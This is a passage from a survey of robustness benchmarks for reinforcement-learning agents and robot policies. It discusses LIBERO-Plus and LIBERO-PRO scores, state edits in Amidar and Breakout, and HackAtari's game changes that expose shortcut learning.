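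Smaller differences between methods depend on the exact training rate. Under the easier video backgrounds, PIE-G lost 23.3% and another method, SRM, lost 25.4%. If SRM's training rate were 65% instead of 67%, its loss would be 23.1%, slightly smaller than PIE-G's.

Relative loss can also make a weak policy look better than it is. In the driving test with new road layouts, the method DrQ lost 58% of its training score, while every other method lost more than 80%. But DrQ had scored only 38 in training, when five of the other six scored about 90. Yuan and colleagues suspect that DrQ had stopped responding to the images and chose from much the same spread of actions whatever they showed. New images can do little harm to such a policy. DrQ's score of 16 on the new roads was still the highest of the seven, but every method did so badly that this is weak evidence that DrQ coped.

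The regrouping also depends on how changes are classified. New colours could also count as an observation change, because they alter what the camera shows. PIE-G's losses of 30% and 81% would then both fall under observation changes, and their average would not describe either loss accurately.

### What a noise level of 0.10 means

The Robust Gymnasium results that Wibowo and colleagues regrouped include the noise experiment mentioned earlier, which used HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body. The policy had trained with PPO without noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its observations cut its return from 5,751 to 901, while adding the same noise to its actions cut the return only to 3,790. At 0.15, the returns were 616 with observation noise and 3,072 with action noise. The policy seems far more sensitive to noise in its observations than in its actions.

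Noise of 0.10 disturbs actions and observations by different amounts. An action on HalfCheetah is six numbers between −1 and 1, so 0.10 is 5% of the range. An observation is 17 numbers in several units. For a joint angle in radians, 0.10 is nearly 6 degrees. If the simulator reported angles in degrees, the same 0.10 would hardly matter.

The policy also rescales observation noise. If it changes an action by 3 units for every unit of change in a measured angle, observation noise of 0.10 becomes an action error of 0.30, three times the action noise of 0.10 it is compared with. A different policy might shrink the noise instead.

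Wibowo and colleagues warn that two kinds of noise with the same standard deviation are not necessarily equally strong changes. An evaluator could express each noise level as a multiple of the error of a real sensor or motor, or raise each kind of noise until the return halves and report that level. Half the original return is 2,876 here. Observation noise pushed the return below that at a level somewhere below 0.10, while action noise of 0.15 still left the average return above it. But these thresholds would be comparable only once someone related them to real equipment.

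The reward results need separate treatment because they come from new policies from different training runs. Policies trained with noisy rewards and tested without noise earned 6,812 and 6,351, both more than the baseline. The experiment shows that some reward noise may help training, but not how an existing policy responds when the reward changes.

### Eleven studies of methods

Wibowo and colleagues also classified eleven studies by what their experiments changed. Most of these studies propose methods for making agents robust or adaptable. Seven changed the initial state, for example by moving holes or rearranging a maze, and seven changed the transition dynamics, for example by altering mass or friction. Only one changed the reward mechanism, and none changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. The counts add up to more than eleven because four studies changed two components.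 Six of the studies made changes only between training and testing.

This finding covers only those eleven studies. Wibowo and colleagues chose them as illustrations, did not search the literature systematically, and say that the missing tests may exist elsewhere. Tests of observation changes do exist elsewhere, since RL-ViGen moves the camera and Robust Gymnasium adds noise to observations.

The finding that none of the eleven studies tests observation changes also depends partly on how one classifies appearance. One study changed background colours, which Wibowo and colleagues assign to the initial state but others could count as an observation change. This choice does not affect the finding that none of the studies tests policy implementation.

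### From "robust to this change" to "robust"

A policy that copes with one change may cope with another if the same ability helps with both. For example, four of the six methods tested on Adroit (PIE-G, SRM, SGQN and SVEA) aim to withstand visual changes. These four come in the same order under hard colour changes and hard video backgrounds, whether ranked by success rate or by relative loss.

PIE-G's result under hard colour changes did not predict its result under hard camera changes. Of the six methods, it had the smallest loss under the colour changes and the largest under the camera changes, although SRM and SVEA were within one percentage point of it.

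Knowing which component changed does not tell us where such an inference will hold. Static colours belong to the initial state and video backgrounds to the dynamics, yet the rankings agree. In the driving task, Wibowo and colleagues assign both changed weather and new road layouts to the initial state, yet SVEA scored 98 in the easiest changed weather, above the 90 it reached in training, and only 3.3 on new road layouts. Testing one change per component would therefore not be enough.

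Whether a change alters what the policy relies on may better predict its effect. Moving the camera shifts the hand and the pen in the image, and a roundabout requires different steering. New colours and a video background leave the hand and the pen in the same part of the image, and light rain leaves the right steering much the same. This explanation fits the scores, but none of these experiments was designed to test it.

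A policy that copes with a mild change will not necessarily cope with a stronger one. On the robot-arm tasks, SRM lost 66% and SGQN 65% at the middle level. At the hardest level, which added the video background, SRM lost 86% and SGQN 66%.

A policy that passes tests of single changes can still fail when those changes are combined. Suppose the delivery robot normally reads door plates but counts its own moves when it cannot see them. If only the floor is polished, it reads the plates and finds door 9. If only the lens is fogged, it finds door 9 by counting, provided its motors do not stall. If the floor is polished and the lens is fogged, it cannot read the plates and its count is wrong, so it delivers the parcel to the wrong door.

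Tests that only combine changes cannot show which change lowered the agent's performance. The work of testing every combination grows quickly with the number of components. Five components, each either changed or not, give 31 altered conditions, even before varying the strength or timing of the changes.

Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods also varied by component in their own small grid-world experiments, and they conclude that a robustness claim should cover only the conditions tested. This is the safest rule for reporting results, though the colour and video scores suggest that it is slightly too strict for inference. Still, anyone who extends a result to an untested change needs a reason to think that the policy will handle it in the same way as the tested one.

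### Why coverage stays narrow

Some changes are much easier to simulate than others. Mass, friction and colour are already settings in most simulators, so an evaluator can alter them with a line of code. Simulating a burst pipe or a person who keeps getting in the way requires new objects and new behaviour.

Each added condition also takes computing time. Cobbe and colleagues designed their games to run thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, but training on one game still took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Packer and colleagues studied only changes in dynamics and ran 49,410 experiments, counting every combination of training settings, training version and test version.

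A trained network usually accepts inputs of one size and produces a fixed number of outputs, which rules out many changes to the environment. All Procgen games use images of 64 by 64 pixels and the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. When Yuan and colleagues replaced one robot arm with another, they used a controller that kept the number and meaning of the actions the same. New objects cause a similar problem for policies that receive a list of positions instead of an image. If the list has no entry for a newly added cart, the policy cannot detect the cart, so a collision with it is weak evidence about what the policy learned.

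Policies are also easier to compare when the change is preset. If a cart appears across door 6 before the run, every policy faces the same obstacle from the start. If it appears at step 20, one robot may already have passed door 6 while another is just arriving, and the change may make the task impossible for one of them. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of their generated levels are solvable from the start. For a mid-run change, an evaluator would have to check whether the task is still solvable from every state the agent might be in when the change happens.

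One argument for narrow benchmarks is that a test need cover only the changes people expect in deployment. A robot that will work in a windowless corridor does not need a rain test, and including one in its average score might lead a buyer to choose the wrong robot. Wibowo and colleagues themselves ask only for the "relevant" combinations.

The reply is reasonable for a particular product if someone has listed the expected changes and estimated how large they will be. It is a weaker justification for general-purpose benchmarks, which are not designed for a specific deployment. The physical ranges in the 2018 protocol came from the point at which PPO failed, and Gu and colleagues do not tie their noise levels of 0.10 and 0.15 to any actual sensor or motor.

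Even a good list of expected changes leaves out surprises, and all four benchmarks also omit some changes that owners can easily foresee. For example, a company that moves its policy to a cheaper chip plans the move in advance, and it can test the lower-precision version of the network in the original simulator without building new scenes or objects.

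## Robot benchmarks that change the scene before the first action

Most robustness benchmarks for robots that follow written instructions also make their changes before the run begins. The main example is LIBERO-Plus, released in October 2025. Enough developers have since reported scores on it to show a year of progress on a single test.

### Vision-language-action models and the LIBERO tasks

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and attach a smaller part that outputs movements. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a simple version in *StarVLA-α*, where a small network takes one internal output of the vision-language model and predicts the next several movements at once. Vision-language-action models learn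 mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations.

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on top of a cabinet. Researchers usually test on 40 of them, in four suites of ten. According to *NS-VLA* (2026), "Spatial" varies the layout but keeps the same objects, "Object" varies which object to handle, "Goal" varies the goal in a fixed scene, and "Long" combines two to four steps in one instruction. Each task has 50 demonstrations and 50 starting states for testing.

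The best models now complete nearly all of these tests. CogACT2, which Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) released in November, succeeds in 99.4% of runs. But Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that the 50 demonstrations of a task show almost the same layout. A policy can therefore score well by memorising a path, much as the delivery robot could find door 9 by counting doorways.

### Seven kinds of change

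In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 10,030 altered versions of the 40 tasks. Each version changes one of seven things but keeps the same goal.

| What changes | How | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's starting pose | Joint positions shifted by 0.1 to 0.5 | Physical state |
| Objects | Extra objects from a set of 416, or a target object moved or turned | Physical state |
| Outside camera | Up to twice as far away, shifted around the scene, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees | Image only |
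| Sensor noise | Blur, jitter and similar distortions | Image only |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | Image only |
| Background | New textures for the room or the table | Image only |
| Wording | A longer or less direct instruction | Instruction only |

If the joint shifts are in radians, they range from about 6 to 29 degrees. New textures count as image changes here, although Wibowo and colleagues would class them as changes to the initial state. Only the first two kinds of change affect physical positions. These two kinds account for 3,075 of the 10,030 variants, so a policy that failed all of them and passed everything else would still score 69%. Some of the object variants only add clutter, without moving the target.

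In the standard protocol, a model trains on the original LIBERO demonstrations and then attempts each variant once. Its total score is the share of variants it completes. This score is fairly stable across runs. Liang and colleagues ran CogACT2 through the benchmark five times and got 94.6% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. But a single attempt cannot show how reliably a model succeeds at a given variant.

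### The first results

In 2025, Fei and colleagues tested ten models that had not trained on the altered scenes. The best, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of the unaltered tasks but 69.6% of the variants. It succeeded 93.3% of the time with a new background and 31.9% of the time with a new starting pose. Another model, π0, fell from 94.2% on the unaltered tasks to 6.0% with new starting poses.

OpenVLA-OFT scored 79.5% on reworded instructions, largely because it made little use of the wording. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object.

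The camera results also need careful interpretation, because they partly measure whether a robot has a second view. The test moves only the outside camera, but many models also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which the test leaves unchanged. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.4% of the camera variants with the wrist camera, and a version without it succeeded in 10.4%.

### A year of rising scores

The table gives the percentage of variants completed in each category. All five models trained without LIBERO-Plus data.

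| Model | Arm pose | Objects | Camera | Noise | Light | Background | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 31.9 | 74.2 | 56.4 | 75.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 79.5 | 69.6 |
| ABot-M0 (retrained) | 60.8 | 79.1 | 65.7 | 90.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| π0.5 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 78.4 | 89.0 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| E0.5 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 90.4 | 98.5 | 95.5 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
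| CogACT2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 95.5 | 94.6 |

The ABot-M0 figures come from *RoboSeed*, in which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained that model with a different vision-language model inside it. Their version completed 80.03% of all variants but only 60.77% of those with a new starting pose. The original ABot-M0 has almost the same total, 80.5%, but scores about seven points higher on new starting poses, at 67.9%.

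E0.5 (Lai, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is a world-action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as the robot's movements. It predicts the scene's future three-dimensional layout. It reached 88.78% overall and 83.74% on new starting poses. CogACT2 has since passed it in every category. New starting poses are no longer the hardest kind of change for CogACT2, which does slightly worse with altered objects and with a moved camera.

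Some recent models still do badly on LIBERO-Plus. OpenWAM-α completes 99.3% of the original LIBERO tests, but Liang and colleagues list its LIBERO-Plus score as 69.2%. It completes 76.1% of the tests with new starting poses but only 33.8% of those with new camera positions. *Leap-VLA* (2026), a system from November designed for fast control, also scores 69.2%.

### What the models had practised

"Zero-shot" on LIBERO-Plus means that a model was not trained on the benchmark's own data. The model may still have been trained on similar changes in other data, in which case the variants are not clearly out-of-distribution for it.

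E0.5 had the least training of this sort. Lai and colleagues trained it on 1,777 clean LIBERO demonstrations, without altering the images and without earlier training on robot data, although its geometry networks had already been trained on other images. Its 83.74% is therefore good evidence that a policy can cope with starting poses it was never trained to start from. However, the arm passes through many poses on its way to an object, so some of the new starting poses may have appeared partway through the demonstrations.

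CogACT2's final training on LIBERO also used only standard demonstrations. Its earlier training was much broader, with about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations and examples that Liang and colleagues made by drawing a virtual robot into still images. They varied the arm's starting pose, the camera's height and angle, and the brightness, and added image noise. They say that none of this data was tailored to a benchmark, but the variations resemble four of the seven categories. The 93.0% on starting poses shows that such training can carry over to LIBERO. It is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a kind of change that the training left out.

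Training on altered scenes improves some scores much more than others. Fei and colleagues continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT with more than 20,000 demonstrations from their own generator. Its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5% and its camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its starting-pose score rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Scores from models trained on altered scenes should be grouped separately, as *Leap-VLA* and some other papers do.

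The same model can also be trained differently for different benchmarks. RoboTwin 2.0 is a set of two-armed tasks whose randomised scenes vary the clutter, textures, lighting, table height and instruction wording. E0.5 was trained only in clean scenes and succeeded in 79.9% of randomised ones, but Lai and colleagues had distorted and blended the training images for this benchmark. A version trained without these alterations, for half as long, succeeded in 35.0%. The longer training may explain part of the gap, but the two versions differed by only about three percentage points on clean scenes.

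### How far the scores carry

The rise from OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6% to CogACT2's 94.6% is real progress, from failing nearly one variant in three to failing about one in 18. Comparisons between categories are weaker evidence than comparisons between models because, as Ma and colleagues caution, the categories differ in difficulty and composition. CogACT2 scores 99.6% for light and 90.2% for objects, but this does not show that it is more robust to changes in light, since nobody has matched a change of shadow to a displaced bowl for difficulty.

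The difficulty levels are similarly limited because, like the "Extreme" settings of Packer and colleagues, they record only what was hard for earlier policies. Fei and colleagues graded the variants from 1 to 5 by how often four models succeeded at them. The grading still separates easy variants from hard ones for a newer model, as *Leap-VLA* reports 80.4% success at level 1 and 53.3% at level 5.

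Each variant also changes only one kind of thing. Fei and colleagues separately tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition, to see whether a second change does proportionally more damage when the first is already present. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of unaltered runs, 60% with a moved camera and 75% with extra clutter. If clutter removed the same fraction of successes with or without the moved camera, the policy would succeed in 0.60 × 0.75 / 0.90, or 50%, of runs with both changes. The measured success rates were consistently lower than this calculation predicts. High scores on single changes are therefore likely to overstate how well a policy handles several at once.

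CogACT2's RoboTwin results are consistent with this, although it has not been tested in the same experiment. After training on clean scenes only, CogACT2 succeeded in 90.4% of clean scenes and 74.0% of randomised ones. Another model, Fast-WAM, fell from 77.8% to 1.9%.

A public test can also influence later models that were never trained on it. A team can try ten designs, run each on LIBERO-Plus and publish the best. *NS-VLA* reports using the benchmark for neither training nor model selection. Mentioning model selection is useful because a statement about training data alone would not rule out such selection. There is no evidence that it explains the results of CogACT2 or E0.5. One check is whether a model keeps its lead on tests that rearrange the scene differently.

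### Objects that trade places

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) alters the same LIBERO scenes, but policies that rely on memorised paths do much worse on it. It changes objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0.0%. Its two hardest parts, as Singh and Kanjilal explain them, are a position test that swaps fixed pairs of objects and a task test that gives the policy a new task. A policy that replays its old path then reaches for the wrong object.

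CogACT2 has the highest average of the models that Liang and colleagues compare on this benchmark, but it is only 63.2%. It scores 98.9% on reworded instructions and 87.7% on changed object appearance, but 32.7% on changed positions and 33.5% on changed tasks. E0.5 scores 23.1% on positions and 22.2% on tasks. CogACT2 scores 90.2% on LIBERO-Plus's object variants, far above its position and task scores here, probably because many of those variants add clutter or move the target while keeping its relation to its neighbours, so something close to the practised movement still works.

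An average score can hide complete failure on some tests. Singh and Kanjilal note that OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the position or task tests. Small differences in procedure also affect scores. Lai and colleagues list π0.5 at 1.1% on the task test, while Liang and colleagues list it at 25.3%. Singh and Kanjilal found a similar gap and traced it to which instruction the evaluator gives the policy.

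Singh and Kanjilal trained their own policy, RageVLA, on 132,610 generated demonstrations with objects and furniture in new places. It averages 55% on LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests, against at most 11% for six earlier models. The training did not use LIBERO-PRO's layouts, but random placement can swap two objects, so the policy had practised this kind of change.

RageVLA receives a list of object positions alongside its images. Shuffling the positions in the list while leaving the images correct reduced success on the Object suite from 96.5% to 21.5%. The shuffling would not have affected a policy that merely replayed a path, so this drop is stronger evidence about what the policy relies on than another few points of success would be.

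THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) uses a different set of simulated tasks. According to Fei and colleagues, it varies objects, backgrounds, lighting and cameras, but not the arm's starting pose, the wording of instructions or sensor noise. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests can mislead because they capture complex changes poorly, and it reworks both the evaluation and the data. The example command in its code runs ten trials per task. Repeated trials help to distinguish a policy that always fails at a task from one that fails only sometimes.

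### What happens after the first action

Fixing every change in advance lets an evaluator compare two models case by case. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this on all 10,030 variants and reported 86.21% success for its model, compared with 84.45% for π0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 2.4 points for the gain. The paper groups its model with those adapted on LIBERO-Plus, so the gain is not zero-shot. Preset changes also match many real ones, such as a camera that is mounted slightly too high and stays there for every run. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests differences like this, including a shifted robot base, which lowers π0.5's success on the Spatial suite from 98.4% to 89.6%.

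The weakness of these benchmarks is that the scene stays fixed once the policy starts acting. If a can starts ten centimetres to the left of its usual place, a policy can locate it in the first image, plan a reach and grasp it without using another image. If someone moves the can during the reach, the same policy misses it. Most policies do use new images, but not at every step. RageVLA, for example, plans 20 actions and carries out ten before it replans. If the can moves just after an image is taken, the next ten actions don't account for the move, and no preset test measures how much that delay hurts performance.

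LIBERO-Plus also does not change the transition dynamics. No variant makes a bowl heavier, a table more slippery or a motor weaker, so the benchmark does not test cases where familiar actions gradually lead to unfamiliar states. Nor does it disturb the robot's actions. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested 17 perturbations of actions, observations, surroundings and instructions in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, and found that models were most fragile when the actions changed.

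States that arise only partway through a task, such as when a bowl slips from the gripper or a drawer sticks half open, are even harder to reach. A policy sometimes gets into such a state by its own mistake during a LIBERO-Plus run, but the evaluator cannot choose which state, and the final success or failure does not show whether the policy recovered. Better policies also visit fewer of these states, so a score of 94.6% is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks. Evaluators can create the states deliberately by changing the scene while the robot acts, as LIBERO-MAX and CALVIN-MAX do, or by starting the policy in the middle of another run, as RoboRecover does.

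## Editing a game's state or rules

An evaluator who arranges a scene before a robot acts cannot choose which states the robot meets later. Video games offer more control because the program stores the game's full state as a list of numbers, such as the player's position, the bricks still standing and the score. An evaluator can change one of these numbers to put a trained agent in a chosen state, or change it at every step to in effect replace one of the game's rules.

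### States that no policy could reach

Keeping test data separate from training data is harder in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because the agent's choices determine which states it trains on. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) therefore sorts states by how an agent could reach them. An *on-policy* state is one that the agent visits with probability above a tiny threshold when it follows its learned policy from the usual start. An *off-policy* state is one that this agent does not visit but some other policy would. An *unreachable* state is valid under the game's rules, but no policy leads to it from the usual start.

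| States | Example in the office corridor | Ability they test |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The robot is at door 5, on its way to door 9 | Repetition |
| Off-policy | The robot is at door 11, still carrying the parcel | Interpolation |
| Unreachable | The robot is at door 5, and door 6 has lost its plate | Extrapolation |

An agent has high repetition performance if it meets two conditions in every on-policy state:

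|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β

Here v̂(s) is the return that the agent predicts from state s, v_π(s) is the average return it actually gets by following its policy from s, and v\*(s) is the return of the best possible policy. Because the thresholds δ and β are small, the agent must predict its own return accurately and do almost as well as possible. Interpolation applies the same conditions to off-policy states and extrapolation applies them to unreachable states, but in both cases they must hold whichever action the agent takes first.

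Agents are usually tested in their training environment, which measures only repetition. Even interpolation can be too easy a test. An agent that stores a separate number for every state and action, and visits every reachable state during training, could pass tests of both repetition and interpolation by looking up its answers, without generalizing at all. It would have no entry for an unreachable state. Unreachable states also help an outside evaluator who has no record of the training runs, because the evaluator can be sure the agent never practised in them, whereas it may have practised in any off-policy state.

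Witty and colleagues used two measures. *Total accumulated reward* is the reward that the agent collects from the chosen state onwards. *Value estimate error* is v̂(s) − v_π(s), the predicted return minus the actual one. If an agent predicts 40 from an altered board and collects 4, the reward alone does not show whether the agent played badly or little reward was available, but the error of 36 shows that the agent misjudged the state. The error does not measure how well the agent plays, since an agent that predicts 4 and collects 4 has no error even if a better policy would collect 40. Because the optimal value, v\*, is usually unknown, Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on the altered boards to see how much reward was available there.

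### What went wrong in Amidar

Witty and colleagues ran their tests in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid, earns points the first time it covers each whole line segment, and must avoid five enemies. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so that they could edit its state. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the return of each possible action from the last four screen images and takes the action with the highest predicted return.

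They made five kinds of edit, all before the first action. The right-hand column gives the reward of an agent that trained with the edit, as a percentage of the baseline reward.

| Edit | Reward after training with the edit |
|---|---|
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Shift one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Fill one to four segments in advance | 77% |
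| Start the player at a random free position | 90% |

The agent trained on the original game did worst when some segments were already filled or when the player started somewhere new. It mostly stood still, and often lost without covering any segments. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude, even though the edit put the player slightly closer to finishing the level. The boards were playable, since agents that trained on them earned 77% and 90% of the baseline reward. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game safer, so that agent probably trained badly, and its score is weak evidence of what was possible.

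The original agent also overvalued unfamiliar states. In the unaltered game, its reward predictions had small errors and were about equally often too high and too low. In off-policy and unreachable states, it always predicted more reward than it collected, and the errors were largest where it collected least. An operator therefore could not have used the agent's predictions as a warning that it would fail.

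Witty and colleagues created off-policy states by letting people play first, by inserting 10 or 20 random actions, and by having the agent take over another trained agent's game midway. The last method was a forerunner of the relay tests that evaluators now use on robots. Games started from off-policy states lasted longer than games started from unreachable ones, and the agent overvalued the off-policy states less.

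Some changes to training improved generalization. One agent took 50 random actions at the start of every training game, so it learned from more varied positions. It beat the baseline agent in every condition and collected almost twice as much reward from human starts and on all five kinds of altered board. A smaller network also helped, but training until the score stopped rising made generalization slightly worse.

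These are results from 2018, for one game and one family of algorithms. The method has lasted better than the numbers.

### Why it helps to change one thing

Suppose a person plays Amidar for 500 steps, then hands over to the agent, and the agent loses at once. The player character is in an unusual place, the person has filled an unusual set of segments, and the enemies are close. Any of these could explain the loss. Natural changes and new Procgen levels usually have the same problem, because they also alter several things at once.

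Amidar is deterministic, so the same state and actions always lead to the same result. If an evaluator starts two games that differ only in one filled segment, and the agent also acts deterministically, any later difference between the games comes from that segment. In a game with random elements, the evaluator needs to average over many such pairs. Because the edit changes the segment without changing what normally accompanies it, the comparison measures the segment's effect and not just a correlation.

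The conclusion still applies only to the variable and values that the evaluator tried. Filling a segment changes both the picture on the screen and the work that remains, so a single edit does not show which change made the agent play worse. The edit's effect may also differ when the enemies are elsewhere.

*TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) turned this approach into a general tool by rebuilding Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game at any moment, export its state as text, edit the text and resume play. The edit can be a preset perturbation or a change made mid-run.

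One of their tests examined a popular claim that agents trained on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, learn to dig tunnels. Observers had concluded this from seeing agents clear a column of bricks and send the ball through the gap. Tosch and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column and measured how long a trained agent took to hit the remaining brick, repeating this for every brick on the board. An agent that aimed to finish tunnels should have hit the remaining brick quickly in any column. This agent quickly cleared one central column, was somewhat slower to clear the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left, and took about equally long to hit the rest. It sent the ball to much the same places whatever the board looked like. The test covers only one agent, but for that agent it is better evidence than watching it play.

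The same agent coped well with another edit, in which Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in 72 directions. The agent scored from most of them, including angles it may never have encountered in training. It scored nothing when the ball started horizontally, but no agent could have, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever.

In Amidar, enemies normally follow fixed paths. Tosch and colleagues gave them new ways of moving and placed them close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well because it used its jump, which lets the player pass enemies unharmed. When a second edit removed the jump, the agent died quickly under every new kind of movement, which suggests that it had memorized the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies in general.

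### HackAtari and the Pong opponent that stands still

Rebuilding a game takes a lot of work, and the source code of the original Atari games is not public. HackAtari instead edits the console's memory while the original program runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which had 50 variations of 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version, with more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

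Its best-known edit is to Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent could learn to watch the opponent and ignore the ball. This is *shortcut learning*, relying on a feature that accompanied the right action during training but is not what makes it right. Maps that highlight the parts of the image that influence an agent do not reveal this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly.

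To test for the shortcut, HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, HackAtari resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent returns the ball. Pong stores this position in memory cells 21 and 50. The edit must change cell 21, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step.

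Blüml and colleagues trained or downloaded agents that had learned only the original games, then ran them on the changed ones. Each table cell gives the score before and after the change. The agents' scores are averages over the middle half of their runs, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad runs. DQN, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN predict the return of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly.

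| Change | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 5,165 → 22 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 6,198 → 0 | 8,349 → 28 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
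| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 7,766 → 81,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 4,017 → 6,269 | 5,116 → 4,594 | 1,358 → 20,384 |

Since points mean different things in different games, Blüml and colleagues also calculated a performance change. They subtract the score of a player that acts at random from each score, then divide the difference by the original margin over random play:

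PC = [(changed − random on changed) − (original − random on original)] / |original − random on original|

A random player scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's margin over random play falls by 85%, from 38.6 to 5.6, while IMPALA's falls by 10%, from 29.6 to 26.6. Subtracting the random player's score matters most in Asterix, where a random player scores 2,062 points in the changed game, up from 219. i-DQN's score there rises by 56%, but its margin over random play rises by only 11%.

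The measure depends on an accurate score for random play. For Bowling, Blüml and colleagues list 63 points for random play, although earlier work reported 23. If 63 is right, DQN's 34 points in the original game were already worse than random play, and a percentage change from that score means little.

IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 changed games that people also played. SCoBots, which apply decision trees to a list of the objects on the screen, had the smallest overall drop, 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of those 15 games.

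Describing the screen as objects helps with some changes but not others, just as the better choice of visual method on Adroit depended on what changed. In Boxing, making the player red cut PPO's score from 99 to −1, while a PPO agent that sees objects only as black-and-white shapes stayed at 96. When the two boxers swapped sides, PPO scored 57 and the agent that sees shapes scored −65.

Seemingly minor details of an edit can also change which agent scores higher. In one version of Freeway with stopped cars, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA 35. In another, where the cars stop at the edge, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11. A single variation is therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles stopped cars in general.

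### Is the changed game merely harder?

A lower score after a change may only mean that the game has become harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore mostly choose changes that should make a game easier, such as stopping the cars in a game about crossing a road. If people then do better and an agent does much worse, added difficulty seems a poor explanation for the agent's drop.

To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the data of 128. Each person practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, was tested on it for 15 minutes, and then played the changed version for another 15 minutes. Scores rose on 13 of the games. They fell slightly on BankHeist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly on MsPacman, where it replaces the maze. Measured relative to random play, scores on MsPacman fell by about 37%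 for people and 98% for PPO.

The study supports the claim that people cope with these changes, but the comparison favours them. The changed game always came last, so players had more practice by then. The instructions for at least one game, Freeway, told players that all the cars would be stopped, but the agents got no such notice. People also had less skill to lose, since they averaged −15 in ordinary Pong, about what PPO scored after its collapse. These differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 34 to 0 in Freeway with the cars stopped, but they make the size of the gap between people and agents hard to interpret.

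A more direct check is to train the same algorithm on the changed game. If it learns to play well there, the change did not make the game too hard for it. Delfosse and colleagues did this for PPO in the 2024 study, with shorter training than in the later study.

| Change | Original game | Changed game, trained on original | Changed game, trained on changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
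| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| MsPacman: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| DonkeyKong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

This largely answers the objection for Pong, Boxing and MsPacman. PPO can learn the changed games about as well as the originals, even MsPacman, which people found harder after the change. The low scores in the middle column therefore come from what PPO learned in training.

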